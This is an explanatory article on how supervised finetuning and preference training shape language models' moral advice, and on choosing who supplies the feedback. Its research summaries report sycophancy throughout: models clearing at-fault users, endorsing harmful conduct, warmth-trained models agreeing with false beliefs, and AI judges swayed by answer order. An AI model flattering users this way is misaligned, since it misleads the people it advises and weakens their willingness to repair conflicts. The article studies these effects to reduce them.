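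The second score, the Dirichlet-multinomial loss, models the distribution of votes instead of a single probability. It improved more, falling by 24% to 32% on Anecdotes. On Dilemmas it fell by about 29% for Zephyr and Mistral and 5% for Llama. A developer could also reach opposite conclusions about a model depending on which score they used. GPT-4o, which the researchers didn't finetune, had the lowest cross-entropy on Dilemmas, at 0.669, but the worst Dirichlet score there.

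BERT and RoBERTa, older models that classify text and don't write answers, still had better cross-entropy than any of the three finetuned models. Predicting the crowd's verdict doesn't seem to require a model that can give advice. The models in this study learned only to answer yes or no, so the gains don't extend to justifications. At least two of the three were "Instruct" versions, already trained to follow instructions. For those models, the experiment measures what extra finetuning on verdicts adds, not what SFT does to a model that has only been pretrained.

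### Training for warmth

Finetuning can also worsen a model's judgement when the developer only meant to change its tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and their errors included wrong medical advice and support for conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, particularly when the user expressed sadness. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) put that increase at 40% in a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute.

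These tests measured factual beliefs, so they don't show how warmth training affects verdicts on a quarrel between siblings. Still, the finding about sadness is worrying for advice, because people who ask whether they wronged someone are often upset. The warm models also did as well on standard tests as they had before warmth training. A developer who ran only standard tests would pass a warm SFT model on to preference training and might later blame preference training for the flattery.

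### Which stage makes models side with users

Researchers usually blame preference training for sycophancy. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of RLHF, describes sycophancy as a possible result of aligning a model too strongly to users' views. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this in the data that developers train on. In three preference datasets with 1,445 advice questions, the chosen answers validated the user more often than the rejected ones (38% against 33%) and were indirect more often (58% against 54%), but framing did not differ significantly. In 10,000 pairs from another dataset, chosen answers again scored higher on validation and indirectness.

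This shows which way the training signal leans, but not how far it moves a model or how sycophantic the model was beforehand. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured both directly in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open model families whose developers have released a checkpoint from each stage of training: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). SmolLM3 went through APO, a method related to DPO. OLMo and Tülu went through DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

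Yang and colleagues ran three benchmarks on every checkpoint. SycEval measures how often the model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one after pushback, on questions about mathematics and medicine. An opinion test measures how often the model sides with a user's stated views, so 50% is neutral. For the third benchmark, ELEPHANT, the researchers averaged four of the scores. All figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

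| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference | Final | SFT to preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 | −5.4 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 | +3.3 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 | −5.8 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 | +2.2 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 | +7.2 |
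| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 | −2.4 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 | +4.0 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 | −0.8 |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in 4 of the 9 comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase after SFT was 11.7 points, in OLMo's opinion score, and it came from the last stage of reinforcement learning. Anyone who compared only the SFT model with the final one would have wrongly attributed those points to preference training.

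The ELEPHANT rows matter most for advice, and the big rise in them comes with SFT. Among OLMo's coherent answers to at-fault posters, the share that validated the poster rose from about 20% before SFT to 74% after it. Framing acceptance was high even in the base models, so the tendency to accept a user's account as given seems to start in pretraining. SFT doesn't raise every kind of sycophancy, since SycEval scores were lower after SFT than in the base model.

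The 92% figure slightly overstates the case. A neutral model would score 50 on the opinion test, so Tülu's SFT score of 84.8 is 34.8 points above neutral, and its score after preference training is 42.0 points above. Measured from neutral, SFT accounts for 83% of the tilt. Scores this high also leave little room to rise, and the 7.2 points Tülu gained in preference training closed nearly half the remaining distance to 100.

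The results also depend on the choice of ELEPHANT scores. The four-score average leaves out indirectness on at-fault posts, which DPO raised by 18 points in OLMo and 16 in Tülu. It also leaves out framing on those posts, which DPO lowered by 17 points in OLMo. Averaging all seven scores that Yang and colleagues report would turn Tülu's small fall into a small rise, from 79.1 to 80.6, and make the count 5 of 9. The changes would still be small compared with the effect of SFT. But preference training made two of these three models considerably vaguer with people in the wrong, which matters to a developer who wants the model to answer them plainly.

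Yang and colleagues report the flipped pairs separately. After SFT, SmolLM3 cleared both parties in 71% of pairs, OLMo in 81% and Tülu in 98%. After preference training, SmolLM3's rate fell to 47%, though a small part of that drop may come from an increase in answers without a usable verdict. OLMo's rate rose to 88% and Tülu's to 99%. Tülu had in effect become the model that never finds fault, so sampling more one-word verdicts from it would hardly ever produce a pair in which one answer faults the user.

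A single score can be misleading, as it is for the base models. SmolLM3's cleared both parties in 0.1% of pairs and OLMo's in 98.6%, because each gave almost the same label to every post.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They recorded a model's internal activity as it gave answers that agreed with a user and answers that didn't, and took the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". Pushing SmolLM3 and Tülu along this direction made their answers clearly more sycophantic, but had little effect on OLMo. They then measured how strongly each training example activated the direction. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each model family were all SFT datasets.

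This is weaker evidence than the checkpoint scores. OLMo's top dataset and Tülu's both consist of mathematics word problems about people, such as a Mr. Johnson taking his children to the pool. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples tend to contain named people and cheerful words, so the direction may partly track a pleasant tone. Counting examples also measures influence only roughly, because an SFT example and a preference pair teach a model differently. In all three families, the chosen answers scored higher on the direction than the rejected ones. That fits what Cheng and colleagues found and shows that preference data does push models towards sycophancy, even if the shift in these models had mostly happened before preference training.

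The results may not carry over to the much larger models that most people use, and this is hard to check because few developers release their intermediate checkpoints. Preference training could also still be an indirect cause of the flattery, since stronger models that had been through it wrote a sizable part of the SFT data. If those models learned to flatter from raters, SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu could have picked it up by imitation. As a first check, Yang and colleagues scored a dataset of human preferences and found that it activated the direction less than either the SFT or the preference data did, but one dataset can't rule out this explanation. A better test would be to finetune the same base model twice, once on answers written by people and once on answers written by a preference-trained model, and to measure both versions before any preference training.

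## Choosing who gives the feedback

A woman tells her manager that a colleague keeps leaving early, and the manager gives him a formal warning. She then learns that he was going home to look after his sick father, and asks a chatbot whether she wronged him. One answer is that she did nothing wrong, because she had been doing his work and had no way of knowing about his father. Another is that she should have spoken to her colleague before going to the manager.

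To make a preference pair, somebody has to mark one of these answers as better. That could be the woman herself, a paid rater, the readers of a forum, an ethicist, a group of citizens or another language model. They won't all pick the same answer, and the trained model will tend to give the kind of answer its source of feedback usually picks.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely explain why a rater's judgement should count, and distinguishes three possible reasons. Raters may apply the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time to assess, in which case the developers can overrule them. They may supply evidence about what is true or what the community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide the matter because they represent the wider public, in which case developers should sometimes accept decisions they disagree with. The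 woman has no such authority over her own case, since it also affects her colleague and nobody has asked him.

### The users being advised

Users are the cheapest source of feedback, because they are already reading the answer and a thumbs-up button costs almost nothing. They also know best whether the model has understood their situation. But when they ask whether they behaved badly, they have a personal stake in the answer, which can bias their ratings.

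In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how this interest affects ratings. They ran a large test of models and three experiments on people.

In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 models a total of 11,587 prompts and measured the action endorsement rate. Four of the models were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all four also appeared in the ELEPHANT tests. The other seven were open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen.

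On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often on average. On 2,000 AITA posts where readers had faulted the poster, the models judged the poster not at fault in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. The news site The Decoder described a case where somebody had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit said that since there were no bins, visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins.

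The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users "49% more often than humans", appears to be the average of three gaps in percentage points (48, 51 and 47), not a ratio. The rate also leaves out most of the answers, because it counts only those that took an explicit stance. The median model did so in only 885 answers to the advice questions and 1,432 to the harmful statements. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted the remaining answers in various ways.

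In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas where Reddit readers had faulted the poster and GPT-4o had cleared them. Each person read a reply that either affirmed or faulted them, in a warm, humanlike style or a neutral, machinelike one. The second experiment, with 801 people, used the replies in the neutral style and told each participant that their reply came from either a person or an AI system, although AI had written all the replies.

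In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and unacceptable. The affirming version endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots did.

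This table gives the estimated effect of affirmation compared with disapproval, in points on seven-point scales:

| | Imagined dilemma, style varied | Imagined dilemma, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

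In the live chats, affirmation made people about 25% more sure that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise, make things better or change their behaviour. Participants in the imagined dilemmas also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read an affirming reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one. Neither the style of the reply nor its stated source significantly changed its effect on how people judged themselves, although they trusted a reply less when they thought it came from AI.

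Participants also trusted the affirming model more, and in the first and third experiments they were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from the affirmation itself. The disapproving replies may have made people unusually apologetic. Cheng and colleagues note that people often took neutral replies as approval, which would make a neutral condition hard to design. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined dilemmas avoid that problem because readers had faulted the poster in all four, but participants had less at stake in them.

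The last row of the table matters most for training, though. People gave a higher rating to the answer that took their side, even in dilemmas where other people would have faulted them.

Training can turn a slight preference, such as half a point on a seven-point scale, into a large change in behaviour. Suppose users prefer the affirming answer in 60 out of 100 otherwise similar pairs. Affirming is then always more likely to earn a good rating, so a model trained on those ratings will learn to do it almost always, rather than 60% of the time, unless something else counts against it. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after a backlash over its flattery.

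Asking users to rate objectivity instead of quality probably wouldn't solve this. Participants called the affirming chatbot "objective" and "fair", and the preprint reports that they mentioned objectivity about as often with that version as with the other. In the experiment on stated source, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

Developers could still ask users narrower questions. The woman can tell them whether the answer got the facts right and addressed her question. Some weeks later, she could report whether she talked to her colleague and how it went. Her report would be closer to the long-term social outcomes that Cheng and colleagues want developers to consider, though developers would still hear only her side.

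### Paid raters

Paid raters have no stake in the woman's quarrel, and a developer can give them instructions, but they cost more than a thumbs-up button. Cheng and colleagues paid $4 for a 20-minute session, or $12 an hour. At that rate, a five-minute comparison costs $1, and having three people judge each of 10,000 pairs costs $30,000 before fees and checking.

Developers have chosen raters in different ways. Coyne describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model built with RLHF. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't filter them for agreement. OpenAI's approach would teach a model what the company's researchers think about reporting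 a colleague, while Anthropic's would teach it what that group of crowdworkers thinks.

The wording of the question should also match the purpose. Coyne's distinctions would give something like this for the woman's case:

| What the developer wants | What to ask the rater | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own norm | Which answer better fits our guidance? | Usually as an error |
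| Evidence about what is true | Given what you know, which answer is right? | As a reason to doubt the label |
| Evidence about community views | Which answer would most people here accept? | As a fact to record |
| A decision with public authority | As a representative of the public, which answer should the chatbot give? | As a dispute to settle by a fair procedure |

High agreement among raters is not always a good sign. If the developer wants to know how the public divides over reporting colleagues, removing raters who disagree destroys that information. Instructions can also be too vague. OpenAI told raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whether to judge by company policy, public opinion or their own conscience. Coyne expects such instructions to produce a mixture of all three and suggests this may partly explain why raters so often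 disagree.

He also warns against overstating raters' influence. A developer might advertise that representative members of the public shaped the model's advice, even though it overruled them whenever they disagreed with staff. The developer would then seem less responsible for bad advice while still controlling what the model advises.

Even well-instructed raters can judge advice partly on things that have little to do with whether it is sound. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by people and the rest by language models. They guessed the source of each justification and said how far they agreed with it.

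Participants did better than chance at guessing whether a person or AI had written a justification, but got fewer than 75% right. They had no overall preference for justifications written by people, and they favoured the AI-written ones in particularly difficult moral scenarios. Yet they were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed AI had written it, whether or not it had. Length, typos, first-person pronouns and cost-benefit words such as "lives" and "save" influenced both their guesses and their agreement. They tended to disagree with cost-benefit reasoning, possibly because they expected it from AI.

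In most preference training, models write both answers, so a general dislike of AI wouldn't favour either. But raters may still favour the answer that sounds more human. They could reject an answer that weighs the woman's extra work against the harm to her colleague because it reads like a calculation, and the model would learn to avoid weighing consequences. The model would then follow a different norm, although the developer had only asked for better answers.

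Developers can reduce the problem by not drawing attention to who or what wrote each answer. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* had American adults judge ten pairs of moral evaluations as if people had written all of them, and only afterwards asked who had written which. Developers can also keep the two answers close in length and check whether the longer one still tends to win. Grading the verdict and the wording separately would also help.

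### Votes from an online community

Forum votes cost almost nothing to collect because readers have already cast them. On Reddit's AITA forum, readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, which is the question the woman is asking. The forum also has enough posts to cover many kinds of everyday conflict.

But readers judged the post and never saw the chatbot's answers. To make a preference pair from their votes, a developer has to identify the verdict in each answer and mark as chosen the answer whose verdict matches the readers'. Votes can't rank two answers that give the same verdict, so if readers fault the woman, a cruel answer that faults her counts as much as a careful one.

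Forum readers also have their own norms. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit verdicts may reflect the biases of a particular population, but report that their results held up when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead. This supports using Reddit verdicts to measure how much models side with users in general. It is weaker support for training on any particular verdict, because a general tendency can be real even if many individual labels are wrong.

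People who post on AITA may also differ from people who ask a chatbot for advice. AITA is for people who are unsure whether they were in the wrong. Someone who feels certain he was right and wants help writing an angry message has less reason to post there, but could easily ask a chatbot. Training data from forum votes would include few people like him, and he may need disagreement more than most.

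### Ethicists and clinicians

An ethicist may notice a consideration that most readers miss, and a clinician may recognise that a question about keeping the peace at home is really about abuse. Such experts are expensive, so a developer needs to know where their judgement improves the feedback.

*Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) compared advice from GPT-4 with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Three groups rated how useful the advice was on dilemmas from the column: people recruited online, Wharton MBA students, and a panel of clergy and academics who specialise in ethics and decision-making. Scientific American reports that the study found "no significant difference" in perceived value, and expertise alone did not lead the panel to favour Appiah's advice.

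In a later study by Dillion and colleagues, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column and put GPT-4o ahead of Appiah on almost every measure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

Developers may still need ethicists despite these results. GPT-4's training data didn't include the test dilemmas but did include many of Appiah's earlier columns, and Terwiesch told Scientific American that the model "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". Some of its skill may have come from the expert it tied with. Also, the raters judged usefulness, which isn't the same as soundness. Penn Today reports that Appiah attributes the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" it had picked up in training. If he is right, ratings like these could reward a model for expressing conventional opinions well.

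Terwiesch, Meincke and their colleague Gideon Nave have since studied how the quality of advice and disclosure of its source affect trust. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026), most people would rather not take ethical advice from a computer, but they feel more positive once they see how good it can be. Together with the moral Turing test, this suggests that ratings of advice depend partly on raters' initial views of AI, and that a rater's standards could shift during a long job.

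Experts would probably be more useful if developers asked them what an answer missed rather than which answer they preferred. A clinician could flag answers that overlook signs of danger, and an ethicist could flag reasons that don't support the verdict. Neither comparison with Appiah tested this or trained a model on experts' judgements.

Relevant expertise may also come from experience. Coyne points out that people in the affected position can often anticipate harms that outsiders can't. Somebody who has held a job while caring for a dying parent may know more than an ethicist about how a formal warning would affect a colleague in the same position.

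### Members of the public who deliberate

A developer can also ask people to think about what the chatbot should take into account, before anyone compares answers. *OpenAI x DFT* describes a trial of this approach with 500 participants, whom the organisers sampled to represent the US population. OpenAI funded the project, which calls its method Democratic Fine-Tuning. The result is a "moral graph", a map of which values people think are wiser than others in a given context. It works like this:

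1. Participants read a contentious question that a user might ask. One was from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and wants to know what to do. Another concerned a parent who is having trouble with a child.
2. Each participant tells a chatbot how ChatGPT should respond. The chatbot asks about personal stories and role models to find the value behind the response. If somebody wants the girl to talk to a local religious leader, the underlying value may be that she should have wise mentors in her life.
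3. The chatbot writes this value on a "values card", with criteria for recognising it in an answer. The participant edits the card until it seems right.
4. Participants read three stories, written by a language model, about somebody who moves from one value to another. In one, a parent who used to focus on instilling discipline now focuses on igniting curiosity. Participants decide whether the person has become wiser, which is not the same as choosing the value they like more.
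5. If most voters agree that the person has become wiser, and few disagree, the organisers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one.

In the abortion case, participants agreed that it is wiser to help a confused person engage with her confusion than to help her just follow her intuition. Republicans and Democrats sometimes proposed different values but agreed that a third value was wiser than both. There were 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider, and the organisers dropped only 2 of them because people disagreed about the direction.

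The process took about 15 to 20 minutes. At the rate Cheng and colleagues paid, 500 sessions of 20 minutes would cost about $2,000, so careful thought from the public need not cost much more than ordinary ratings. Of the participants, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking, and 75% said they had gained substantial respect for people on the other side of the political divide.

The agreement is encouraging, but people who agree that the girl should engage with her confusion can still disagree about whether abortion is wrong. The graph may therefore be a good guide to how a chatbot should approach a difficult question but not to what it should conclude. For example, the woman who reported her colleague could get an answer that expresses every value in the graph without finding out whether she wronged him.

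The stories may also have produced some of the agreement. Each one presented a change of values as a realisation by the character, which encourages readers to see it as progress. A fairer test would be to tell some participants the story in reverse and check whether they still agreed on the direction. The votes were also few: with 500 people judging three stories each, the 71 possible arrows averaged at most about 21 votes each.

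Participants also judged the process without having used a model trained on its results. The organisers planned to have human reviewers or a model score answers against the cards' criteria. They expected satisfaction to fall once the graph had consequences that some people disliked.

Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment uses a related conversation with one person at a time. A language model prompts the person to reflect on examples of behaviour, and the method then uses the conversation to predict how they would judge new ones. Reflection might make the woman's feedback more considered than a quick thumbs-up. But a reward model built around her views would still leave out her colleague's, so this approach suits personal taste better than disputes with other people.

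### Written rules

A developer can write down what a good answer does instead of collecting thousands of judgements. For the woman's case, a rule might be "Advise people to raise a problem with the person concerned before they report it, unless that would be unsafe." Under this rule, the answer that faults her is the better one. Rules are easy to write and change, and outsiders can criticise them.

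A rule still needs a person or a model to apply it. Coyne describes how DeepMind asked human raters whether answers broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". In Constitutional AI, a language model applies the principles instead. The developers' views then influence the feedback through the principles, but how the model interprets a word such as "unsafe" depends on what it learned from its training text. That interpretation may reflect independent moral reasoning, common opinion or some of each, and the developers can't easily tell which.

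The public can also choose the principles through an outside group selected to represent it, as in a variant called Collective Constitutional AI. *OpenAI x DFT* objects that the right values vary too much between situations for any short document to capture. A doctor, for example, has duties to patients that other people don't have. Supporters of written principles can reply that a developer can add exceptions and examples as problems appear, although the document would then start to look like a collection of cases.

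Existing laws and professional codes are another source of rules, with more authority than a developer's own document. They help most when an answer might recommend something illegal or breach a duty of confidentiality, but much less with the woman's question. If reporting her colleague was lawful and within company policy, both answers comply with the rules, and the developer still has no reason to prefer one.

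### AI judges and simulated people

An AI judge can compare thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few. Coyne notes that in initial studies, AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, and cost much less. But general benchmarks don't test whether a model can tell good moral advice from bad, so a developer has to check the judge on that task.

To validate GPT-4o as a judge, Cheng and colleagues had it sort answers into those that explicitly endorsed the user's action, explicitly did not endorse it, implicitly endorsed it, or were neutral. Compared with human annotators, it was highly reliable at identifying explicit endorsement but not at telling implicit endorsement from neutrality. This is a serious weakness because people in their studies often took neutral replies as approval. If an answer skips the woman's question and tells her how to rebuild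 trust at work, she may conclude that she did nothing wrong, and the judge may miss the implied approval.

AI judges may also share the faults that the training is meant to remove. Models that clear half of the posters whom readers blamed could well prefer answers that clear them, though judging two answers isn't quite the same task as writing one. A judge is likely to be especially lenient toward arguments it wrote itself. Models and people can also respond differently to the same dilemma. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) found that both tended to reject utilitarian choices in morally complex dilemmas, but that models were more sensitive to personal framing.

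To test whether the judge favours the narrator, researchers can give it the same two answers twice, once with the woman's account and once with a faithful account from her colleague. It favours the narrator if it prefers the answer that clears her when it reads her account and the answer that faults her when it reads her colleague's. Reversing the order of the answers shows whether it favours whichever comes first.

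The judge can also play the people involved, as in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' training with simulated stakeholders, or stand in for a whole population. *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* (Milli and colleagues, 2026) proposes simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), in which the model consults a simulated population when a user asks a question. The model picks a population that suits the question, and the user may be able to adjust it. It then collects open-ended judgements from simulated members, combines them into an answer, and shows whom it consulted and how representative the result is.

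Milli and colleagues argue that when a question has no ground truth, the main danger is that the model steers people towards a conclusion instead of helping them reach their own. That is a reasonable worry when one model advises millions of people. But the woman asked for a judgement, and a survey of simulated opinion might or might not help her reach one.

Asking every simulated person each time would also be slow. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose a small group that still represents the rest. Suppose 300 of 1,000 simulated people would fault the woman, and there is room to consult only ten. Ten people picked at random might include only one of the 300.

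Their standard gives each group a claim to places in proportion to its size. With *n* people and *k* places, a group needs at least *ℓn/k* members to claim *ℓ* places, so the 300 can claim three. The claim also depends on how much the members agree. If all 300 would score an unchosen answer at 0.8 or higher, then at least three of the ten chosen answers must each get 0.8 or higher from someone in the group.

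When people's scores for the answers are available, a simple procedure meets this standard. Everyone starts with a budget of 1, and the score needed for approval starts high and gradually falls. Whenever the people who approve of an unchosen answer have at least *n/k* (here 100) left between them, that answer gets a place and the procedure deducts 100 from their combined budget. A group of 300 has enough for three places, and the majority can't use the same budget twice.

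Kraiczy and colleagues tested a version of this method on political questions and AITA posts. The method met a closely related standard more often than random selection or k-means, a common way of grouping similar items. They had no scores from real people, so they tested only how well those chosen represent the simulated pool. If the simulated carers don't think like real carers, choosing fairly among them won't help. For each answer a group is entitled to, the standard also requires only that someone in the group likes it. The study didn't test the last step, in which a model merges the ten answers into one and could still drop the minority view.

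Unsupervised elicitation uses no outside feedback. A program searches for a consistent set of verdicts, meaning that the model can easily predict each one from the others, and then trains the model on that set. This could bring out moral knowledge that the model has but doesn't reliably use. However, verdicts that always excuse the person asking are also easy to predict from one another, so consistency alone can't show that the verdicts are sound.

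### Dividing the work

Coyne recommends splitting the rating task into separate questions and choosing a suitable source of feedback for each. For advice about conflicts, users could report whether the model understood them, and specialists could mark dangers it missed. A representative panel could decide which verdicts are acceptable and when an answer should acknowledge disagreement. Trained raters or an AI judge could then apply those decisions to thousands of pairs of answers, while people who haven't seen the judge's choices check a sample. This costs more than collecting one overall rating, but it means that users who are grateful for the advice don't decide whether it was fair to an absent colleague.

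| Source | Most useful for | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Whether the answer understood the situation | Ratings rise as the model clears more people who were at fault |
| Paid raters | Comparing answers under clear instructions | Longer or more human-sounding answers win with no better reasons |
| Forum votes | Cheap verdicts on many everyday conflicts | Other groups of people reject the same verdicts |
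| Ethicists and clinicians | Missed dangers and weak reasons | Eloquent answers win despite gaps that experts can name |
| Deliberating public | Values and considerations an answer should reflect | Agreement disappears when people see actual answers |
| Written rules | Consistency and openness to criticism | Careful raters apply the same rule in opposite ways |
| AI judges | Applying a tested standard to many pairs | The preferred verdict flips when the other party tells the story |
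| Simulated people | Suggesting views the developer overlooked | Real members of the group don't recognise the views as theirs |

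## Turning judgements into a training signal

Suppose a rater compares two answers to the woman who reported her colleague. One clears her of blame in three warm paragraphs. The other is a single sentence: "You should have spoken to him before you went to your manager." The rater prefers the second, so the developer marks it as chosen.

The rater may have cared only about the verdict, but the chosen answer is also shorter and colder. The pair is equally consistent with a preference for faulting her, for brevity or for bluntness. A model trained on thousands of such pairs could become curt with everybody and still misjudge new cases. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a credit assignment problem and recommends pairs that differ as little as possible.

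### Pairs that differ in one respect

For ethical advice, a developer can hold the verdict fixed and vary the reasons, or hold the reasons fixed and vary the verdict:

| What varies | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons | "Going to your manager first was wrong. He got a formal warning before he had a chance to explain." | "Going to your manager first was wrong. People who get reported tend to find out who did it." |
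| The verdict | "You were doing his work, and he had no chance to explain. On balance, going to your manager first was wrong." | "You were doing his work, and he had no chance to explain. On balance, going to your manager first was fair." |

In the first row, both answers reach the right verdict, but the rejected one bases it on what might happen to her and the chosen one on what happened to him. A rater who looks only at verdicts would call this pair a tie, so raters need instructions to compare the reasons too.

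If the answers in each pair differ only in their verdict and the chosen one always faults the user, the model can most easily learn to fault everybody. To counter this, the developer can add a companion case in which the woman had already spoken to her colleague twice and he had shrugged it off, so the chosen answer calls her report fair. Since only the facts differ between the two cases, the model must use them to get both right.

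Answers sampled from a model rarely differ this neatly, so they have to be edited, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues automated the editing. The model being trained wrote an answer, and a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, revised it lightly. The original became the rejected answer and the revision the chosen one. They did this for 32,000 prompts, which they also used to build three datasets for comparison. On average, the two answers in a revised pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 39% for two answers sampled from the same model and 18% for answers from different models.

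The revised pairs gave the best results of the four datasets. The best model scored 7.65% higher than the original Llama 3 8B on a test of general ability. Having a stronger model write the chosen answers may explain part of that gain, but pairs whose chosen answers GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch worked less well. The reviser's instructions were to improve clarity, correctness and engagement, so the experiment doesn't show that small edits improve moral judgement.

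For advice, the developer would give the reviser a narrower instruction, such as "Change the reasons and leave the verdict and tone alone." It also seems wise to have the reviser make some good answers worse, in addition to improving bad ones. If the edited answer is always preferred, the model may learn the reviser's phrasing along with its reasons.

### Both orders, and ties

An AI judge sometimes prefers an answer because of the order in which the answers appear. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) therefore ran every comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders. If the judge preferred a different answer the second time, they recorded a tie.

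Suppose a developer has a judge compare each of 1,000 pairs of answers twice, swapping the order the second time. The judge picks the same answer both times in 700 pairs, whichever answer is placed first both times in 250, and whichever is placed second both times in 50. That gives 700 usable labels and 300 ties. Asking only once per pair would have given 1,000 labels, with no sign that 300 of them depended on the order.

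Bansal and colleagues also let their human raters answer "equal", but people still agreed with one another on only about 70% of comparisons, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for ordinary chatbot answers. Their judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, agreed with people on 63% of the summaries and 72% of the chatbot answers. The model is weak by current standards, but about 50,000 of its comparisons cost $100, while 2,000 human ones cost $720.

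A tie can mean that two answers are equally good, that they are equally bad, or that the judge is unreliable on this question. It can also mean that ten raters split five to five, though each of them may feel strongly. A developer who stores only the word "tie" can't tell these cases apart later, so it is better to keep the individual votes, the order in which each rater saw the answers, and any comments.

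### Rewards and the penalty for drifting

Most preference training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which converts preferences into scores. It gives each answer a reward, a number for how good raters find it, and assumes that the gap between two rewards determines how often one answer wins:

P(A beats B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is P = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R(A) and R(B) are the answers' rewards. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

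Only the gap between the two rewards matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The rewards can therefore rank two answers to the woman's question but can't show whether either is good. The model also gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent two groups of raters with opposite rankings and instead averages over them.

In RLHF, the developer first trains a reward model to produce these scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual design, which is the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For each preference pair, training reduces this loss:

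−ln σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻))

Here x is the user's question, y⁺ the chosen answer, y⁻ the rejected answer, and ln the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.693 when the two rewards are equal and approaches zero as the chosen answer's reward increases relative to the rejected answer's.

The developer then trains the language model itself to write answers with high rewards. The training maximises the average of this quantity, taken over many questions and over the answers that the model writes to them:

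R(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to question x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. The positive number β sets how heavily the developer penalises drift from the reference. The logarithm, averaged in this way, is called the KL divergence between the two models.

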